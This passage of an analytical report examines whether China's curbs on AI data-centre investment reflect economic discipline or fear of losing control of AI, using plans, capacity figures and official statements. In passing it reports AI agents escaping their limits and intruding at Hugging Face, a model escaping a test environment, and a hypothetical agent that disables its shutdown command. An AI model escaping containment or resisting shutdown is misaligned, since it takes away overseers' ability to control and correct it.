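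Shatian's project fits the national plan less clearly. The town is in the Guangdong hub region, but the cluster Beijing approved for that region is in Shaoguan, about 200 kilometres to the north. Shatian's officials plan to build a park covering 9,000 acres of a barren island by 2030. They can argue that factories and technology companies in Dongguan and Shenzhen need computing nearby, and the national plan allows for that argument. But the park would cost 100 billion yuan, twenty times as much as Jiashan's centre, and would draw investment away from Shaoguan.

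Ulanqab best fits the map of approved clusters. It shares Inner Mongolia's cluster with an area near Hohhot, and Xi asked during his visit for its projects to be finished on schedule. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the city's high-tech zone has signed 109 projects worth more than 700 billion yuan. Twenty-two were under construction in October 2026, with nearly 30,000 workers, according to *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (Xinhua, 2026). In November, after the Opinions and Xi's visit, *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (CNA, 2026) still described a boom and raised the question of whether the drought-prone region had enough water for it.

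Companies pay for much of this. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu train models there, and in August the private company Envision completed what it calls the world's largest single AI computing facility, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). Beijing, the local government and the big developers all want computing centres in Ulanqab, so its growth is not evidence of whether a local government would stop building against its own wishes.

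Even in Ulanqab, investment is growing faster than revenue. In the first half of 2026, investment in the city's computing industry rose 39% and the industry's electricity use rose 90%, while its revenue rose only 12%, according to Xinhua's *From potato capital to token city* (2026). The rise in electricity use means the machines are running. Revenue may lag because prices are falling, or because companies that run their own servers don't pay anyone there for computing. The zone has built 720,000 racks and operates 460,000 of them, or 64%. That is below the national occupancy rate, though a place growing this fast will always have some new racks that are not yet equipped.

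Inner Mongolia's computing capacity does not seem to have grown much faster than the rest of the country's, so its growth is not proof that Beijing has moved building to its hubs. The region's total capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363 exaflops in August 2026, while national AI capacity more than tripled in the fifteen months from June 2025 to September 2026. The comparison is rough because Inner Mongolia's figure includes some ordinary computing.

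Local governments outside the national hubs have also kept spending. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, has a 2-billion-yuan industry fund that had paid out 1.085 billion yuan by June 2026, mainly for electricity and computing infrastructure. The statistics bureau's newspaper reports that the city also subsidises computing and the electricity it uses. Jiangxi is not part of any national hub, but it has made Jiujiang a provincial hub, and the city is in a national pilot scheme for computing with very short delays.

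Xinjiang is also outside the eight hubs, yet it received most of the state investment that Reuters found for the first part of 2025. The warnings have evidently not confined public money to the hubs. Cities that want to build outside them can usually cite another official programme in support.

### What provinces and cities plan to build next

Local governments published their plans for 2026 to 2030 after Xi asked his question, so the plans are a better guide to its effect than finished centres are. All 31 provincial plans mention AI and computing power, and 30 mention large models, according to Economic Information Daily's *差异化布局 AI发展“一盘棋”初具雏形* (2026). Only 23 mention chips by that name, perhaps because the chip industry is harder to enter.

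A province can mention AI in its plan without spending anything on it, and one that left AI out would have seemed to ignore AI Plus. The plans also differ in ways that Beijing would welcome. Hebei, which has an approved cluster, refers to computing power 40 times, more than any other province. Zhejiang promises to move less urgent computing work to western China. Guangxi, in the south, mentions AI 188 times and wants to build a centre for AI cooperation with South-East Asia. If provinces follow these plans, they will specialise more, but none of these examples involves building less.

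The city plans that Yicai's research institute surveyed give clearer evidence of copying. In those plans, 257 cities listed the low-altitude economy, up from 23 five years earlier. Qin (2026) calculates in *257座城市要搞低空经济，怎么看？* that these cities make up 86.5% of all Chinese cities at or above prefecture level. The industries they name as their main sources of output and jobs are much more traditional, led by food processing, with 149 cities, and then farming.

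The average city also replaced about eight of its favoured industries, nearly half of its list, from one five-year plan to the next. Qin suggests that pressure to follow Beijing is one reason. AI chips last roughly five years, so a city could stop favouring computing just when its centre needs new chips.

The survey shows that the habit Xi criticised continued after he criticised it, but it measures enthusiasm for drones rather than spending on chips. The closest count for AI, of 119 cities that name it in their plans, comes from a business account. There is no earlier figure to compare it with, so it doesn't show whether more or fewer cities chose AI after July 2025.

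### When an effect could appear

Computing centres usually take two to three years to build, so projects begun just after Xi's question will open between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Most of those begun after the October 2026 Opinions will open in late 2028 or later. Until then, the number of finished centres will mainly reflect earlier decisions, so a rising total cannot prove that the warnings failed.

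A repeat of the November 2024 survey could show an effect much sooner. If officials and companies were now planning or building far fewer than 400 centres, and the fall was steepest outside the hubs, the warnings or the NDRC's March 2025 limits would be a likely cause. A similar fall inside and outside the hubs would point to scarce chips or tighter finance instead. It would also help to know how many projects local governments have cancelled since July 2025 and whether they cited central rules as the reason.

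The available figures rule out a general halt, because capacity kept growing and towns such as Shatian announced very large projects a year after Xi spoke. But the figures are consistent with a smaller effect. Dozens of counties may have quietly dropped plans for centres of a few hundred chips each, which would have saved them significant sums without noticeably changing the national totals.

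## Which motive fits the record

A complete list of cancelled computing centres would not show why Beijing wanted them cancelled, because officials who fear waste and officials who fear losing control of AI might both tell a county not to build. But only those who fear losing control would object to a cluster of 100,000 chips that is always busy. Officials' actions in such cases are better evidence of motive than their wording, especially since "controllable" has several meanings.

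### What each motive predicts

The table lists what each motive would lead Beijing to do. It leaves out Washington's chip export limits, which hold back Chinese AI spending but are not evidence of Beijing's motives.

| Point | Economic discipline | Worry about loss of control | Which fits the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects cut | Empty or duplicated local centres, especially in indebted places | The largest training clusters, even if they are full | Economic, though building in indebted Guizhou fits neither |
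| Agency that acts | NDRC, finance ministry, bank regulators | Cyberspace regulator, science and security ministries | Economic, but the NDRC also handles AI safety |
| Event that prompts action | Idle chips, debt, falling prices | A model that escapes a test or resists shutdown | Economic in 2025, both by October 2026 |
| Remedy | Contracts with buyers, smaller bond quotas, mergers | Limits on training, tests before release, ways to stop a model | Economic for investment, safety for models |
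| Response to rising demand | Limits loosen | Limits stay or tighten | Mostly economic |

Beijing can hold both motives and act on them through different measures, for example by stopping empty centres and making developers test their agents.

### Which projects, and which agencies

The projects Beijing has tried to stop are mostly small local centres. An official who feared the most capable models would gain almost nothing by closing these centres, because developers train those models elsewhere.

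Very large projects have official support. The industry ministry's five-year plan of September 2026 calls for clusters of 100,000 accelerator cards (boards that carry AI chips), according to OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030*. That is about ten times the size CAICT's researchers consider necessary to train a large general model. State-controlled China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale data-centre parks, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). A government that wanted to slow dangerous AI by limiting investment would probably restrict projects like these first.

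The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) describes data centres still expanding in Guizhou, one of China's most indebted provinces. An official who cared only about debt would stop construction there early. The redirection view explains the expansion better, because Guizhou hosts a national hub. Neither motive explains Chen's finding that some major cities had lost new data-centre investment to towns and counties, which is hard to reconcile with firm central control for any reason.

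The investment warnings came mainly from economic agencies, including the NDRC and the financial regulator, while the cyberspace regulator and the standards committee TC260 wrote about loss of control. In September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, also called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But he was partly concerned that American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, the Straits Times reported. That concern is a reason to strengthen Chinese defences, and possibly Chinese models too.

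The division between agencies is not strict. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, presented a programme for AI safety. At the same briefing his colleague Ren Zhongbao, who had warned provinces against blind investment two weeks earlier, said the output of "emerging pillar industries" could double to more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reported both statements. One department handles waste, safety and growth, so its involvement in a decision is weak evidence of the motive.

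### What prompted action, and what officials proposed

Xi asked his question in July 2025, amid falling prices and surplus factories. He returned to the subject that December, warning officials against superficial growth. Fixed-asset investment had fallen 2.6% in the first eleven months of the year and was heading for its first annual decline since at least 1998, according to Transport Topics' *Xi Warns Officials Against Superficial Economic Gains*. Xi objected to badly chosen investment, which can do harm even while total investment falls. If he had only wanted to cool an overheated economy, he would have had little reason to warn anyone at that point.

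The timing of the October 2026 Opinions fits both motives. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI had escaped their limits and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got out of a British test environment, so the leadership had new reasons to worry about control. But the warnings about crowded industries began a year before those incidents, and the safety sentence in the Opinions repeats what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025.

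Wang also spoke about the year's AI security incidents. According to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), he called for shared safety standards and joint warnings about risks and software flaws, but did not conclude that China should build less. He also said a Chinese model had recently helped to deal with an international incident, with good results. He probably meant the intrusion by the escaped OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. If he meant that incident, Wang was citing an apparent loss of control in the United States in favour of Chinese AI.

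His domestic proposals would cost companies some money but would not limit what they build, their computing power or the size of their training runs. He promised a general AI law, safety standards for every stage of a system's life and regular reviews of the rules. Developers would have to disclose risks and report incidents. He also offered "regulatory sandboxes", where companies try out products under supervision, and said the NDRC wanted to leave more room for trial and error and reduce the cost of compliance.

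The NDRC had struck the same balance in July. Its spokesperson Jiang Yi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and promised to speed up AI legislation, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). The same day, he advertised 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks.

### What happened as demand rose

Demand for computing rose sharply in 2026, which makes the year a useful test. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur attributed much of the increase to AI agents, which use far more tokens, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026). Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business said in November that demand was growing three times faster than supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Inspur and Tencent sell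 computing, so they gain from talk of a shortage, but the big companies' clusters are full, which supports their claims.

Officials responded by planning more capacity. In its plan, the industry ministry sets a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030 and expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure, which probably includes telecom networks. *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (Ma Si, 2026) lists "moderate overcapacity" among the plan's tasks. This is probably a clumsy translation of the usual phrase for building somewhat ahead of demand. Still, if thrift were the ministry's top priority, it would not plan for spare capacity.

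The target of 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030 is weak evidence of restraint. It is not a ceiling, and reaching it from 2,592 exaflops in September 2026 would require China to add about 1,700 exaflops a year, slightly more than the roughly 1,540 it added in the previous twelve months. Capacity would grow more slowly in percentage terms, at about 37% a year compared with 146% over those twelve months.

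The October rule on officials' liability is harder to explain. If the only problem had been too few customers, Beijing should have relaxed its warnings as customers arrived, but it made them stricter. This is probably because demand did not reach the centres it was worried about, many of which have unsuitable chips or are far from customers. An official who wants to prevent waste can therefore support more computing and still oppose a particular county's plan.

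Safety rules tightened as models improved. TC260's framework became more specific with each version, and the cyberspace regulator issued guidelines for agents. This is what a worried regulator would do, but the tighter rules applied to how companies build and run models and did not limit chip budgets.

### Hard cases

The October Opinions as a whole fit both motives, but they make officials liable only for losses and address AI risk through monitoring. In the Opinions, the leadership promotes some other risky technologies, drones and commercial space flight, "on the premise of ensuring safety", which makes safety a condition of their growth. It sets no such condition for AI and asks for safeguards alongside expansion. One phrase is weak evidence in a text full of stock phrases, but it suggests that the leadership could have made AI's growth conditional and chose not to.

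Officials could also present a safety motive as concern about waste. Warnings about a bubble alarm investors less than warnings about losing control of AI, and they would not prompt foreign governments to ask what had gone wrong in a Chinese laboratory. Speeches would not reveal this, so the evidence has to come from the projects that officials stop. Sheng and his colleagues propose warnings for regions where utilisation falls below 40%. According to Guo's figures, servers in many of the largest clusters run at 25% to 40% utilisation, even though those clusters often have long-term customers. If Beijing applied a 40% threshold to individual clusters, closed the large ones and spared small empty centres, concern about waste would be a poor explanation for the closures. So far officials have done the reverse. They also have little need to hide a safety motive, since Chinese regulators publish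 scenarios in which AI competes with humans for control.

Security rules against foreign chips fit neither motive. Constantin notes that the draft national data-centre plan would squeeze out both Nvidia and AMD. A model that resists shutdown is as dangerous on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's, and forcing buyers to use less popular chips would probably leave more data centres idle. Self-reliance explains the rules. If they lower AI spending, they do restrain Chinese AI, but they shouldn't count as evidence for either motive.

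The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 mainly govern who obtains AI technology. They look more like a response to danger because they cover large language models, AI agents and computing clusters, but a regulator who feared what a model might do would care about who can use it. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said foreigners could keep using controlled models through websites and apps. It also said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

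### How long each kind of restraint would last

The motive matters most if AI becomes clearly profitable, because then the two kinds of restraint should part ways.

The first example is a local centre like the one in the earlier cost example, with 1,000 chips, 30 million yuan a year in running costs and 20 million yuan a year in chip costs. If customers pay 9 yuan per chip-hour, the centre loses about 26 million yuan a year when it sells 30% of its hours and makes about 13 million when it sells 80%. At 80%, there is no economic case against the centre. It needs no subsidy, it can repay its bonds, and the officials who approved it have caused no loss they could be punished for. Under the rule that Sheng and his colleagues propose, approvals in the region would then resume without any change of policy. Worry about loss of control would make no difference at either level of sales, because the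 centre is too small to raise that concern.

Suppose a leading developer earns a billion yuan a month from an AI agent that, in tests, sometimes disables the command that shuts it down. The chips are in full use and the loans are safe, so economic discipline gives Beijing no reason to intervene. Fear of losing control would give it more reason to intervene than before the agent made money, because more copies are running, competitors are imitating the design, and the profits will pay for a stronger successor.

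Profit also makes this kind of restraint more expensive. A six-month halt would cost the developer 6 billion yuan in revenue, compared with 600 million if the agent earned a tenth as much. The company, its investors and the city that taxes it would all fight the halt harder. A restraint based on danger should hold or tighten as AI succeeds, but Beijing has not yet had to choose between such a rule and a very profitable product.

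Restraint motivated by concern about waste can return after a boom, because high profits attract new builders, who may again build too much. Sheng and his colleagues warn that if worldwide AI investment fell, local economies could face falling exports, stranded investment and weaker consumption together. The economic pressure to limit building would then be strongest after the most capable systems had already been built.

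Economic reasons for restraint generally weaken as AI succeeds, but concern about jobs is an exception. An AI system that does an employee's work cheaply is profitable for the same reason it threatens jobs. The State Council has already called for caution about the pace of AI in industries with many workers, and Wang promised closer monitoring of job losses and a stronger safety net. If AI began to replace workers in large numbers, this concern could grow along with profits. It would probably slow the use of AI in offices and factories first, and would slow investment only if developers lost customers.

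For now, anyone who expects the investment warnings to slow China's most advanced AI is relying on AI to remain a poor investment.

### Whether economic discipline slows or helps the leading developers

Economic discipline might unintentionally slow the leading developers. They rent some of their computing, so a halt in local building could hurt them if much of that computing comes from state-backed data centres. Their dependence on rented computing may also grow. Xie also said in November that computing rental rose 62% in the first quarter of 2026, and he expects its share of all computing supply to rise from 5% to 30% within three years, Yicai Global reported. Losses at small centres could also make lenders more cautious about the whole industry. This would affect DeepSeek and Moonshot more than Alibaba, which can build its own data centres.

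The opposite claim is that closing weak projects frees chips and money for the strongest developers. Kendra Schaefer's account of planners pooling scarce chips gives this some support. Sheng and his colleagues propose something similar. They want to move public support from construction to models, data and industrial uses, speed up advanced computing facilities, and find new uses for surplus low-end capacity. But they aim to get more value from public money, and do not argue that the savings should go to Alibaba or ByteDance.

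Cancelling a hundred centres with 1,000 chips each would free 100,000 chips, enough for one of the clusters in the industry ministry's plan, but developers would want only some of them because many are brands poorly suited to large models. Cancelling a centre before it orders chips would help more than closing it later, if the supplier could instead make chips that the big companies want.

Any bank credit that became available would help the largest companies little, because they already borrow cheaply.

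Both effects are therefore probably small while Beijing targets only scattered local centres, and the benefit to the leading developers is slightly more plausible than the harm. A suspension of all new data-centre registrations, which Document 13 allows, would reverse that judgement because it would stop good projects along with bad ones and quickly reduce the capacity that independent developers could rent.

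### What would change the verdict

On this evidence, economic discipline explains the investment warnings much better than worry about loss of control does. That worry explains a separate and growing set of rules for models. Several kinds of new evidence could change this conclusion.

Concern about waste would not explain funding cuts to busy facilities, such as the finance ministry refusing bond money to centres with full order books, or regulators telling state banks to stop lending for very large clusters whose operators could repay. Evidence for the economic motive would include smaller quotas for regions with idle chips, the special stress tests that Sheng and his colleagues recommend for loans to computing projects, and a return of funding once the chips were in use.

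Project approvals offer an even clearer test. Officials might reject a 100,000-chip cluster, or require a safety review before training starts, even though the company has customers, electricity and its own funds for it. That would be strong evidence for the loss-of-control view, unless their real objection was to foreign chips. If they rejected the cluster because it was outside the national hubs, that would support the redirection view instead.

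Among official texts, the AI law matters most. China still had no national AI law in early November 2026, although the justice minister had promised in March to speed up work on one and the NDRC repeated the promise twice, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). A law that required developers to disclose risks and follow safety standards would not change the verdict. One that required a licence for training above a certain amount of computing, or let regulators stop a training run, would give Beijing a way to restrain investment on safety grounds. Even then, the licence would count as restraint only if it caused a developer to spend less.

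Smaller changes in wording could be an early sign. The Straits Times reported that existing standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. A future version could require these assessments before a large model is trained. The leadership could also begin to support AI only "on the premise of ensuring safety", as it already does for drones.
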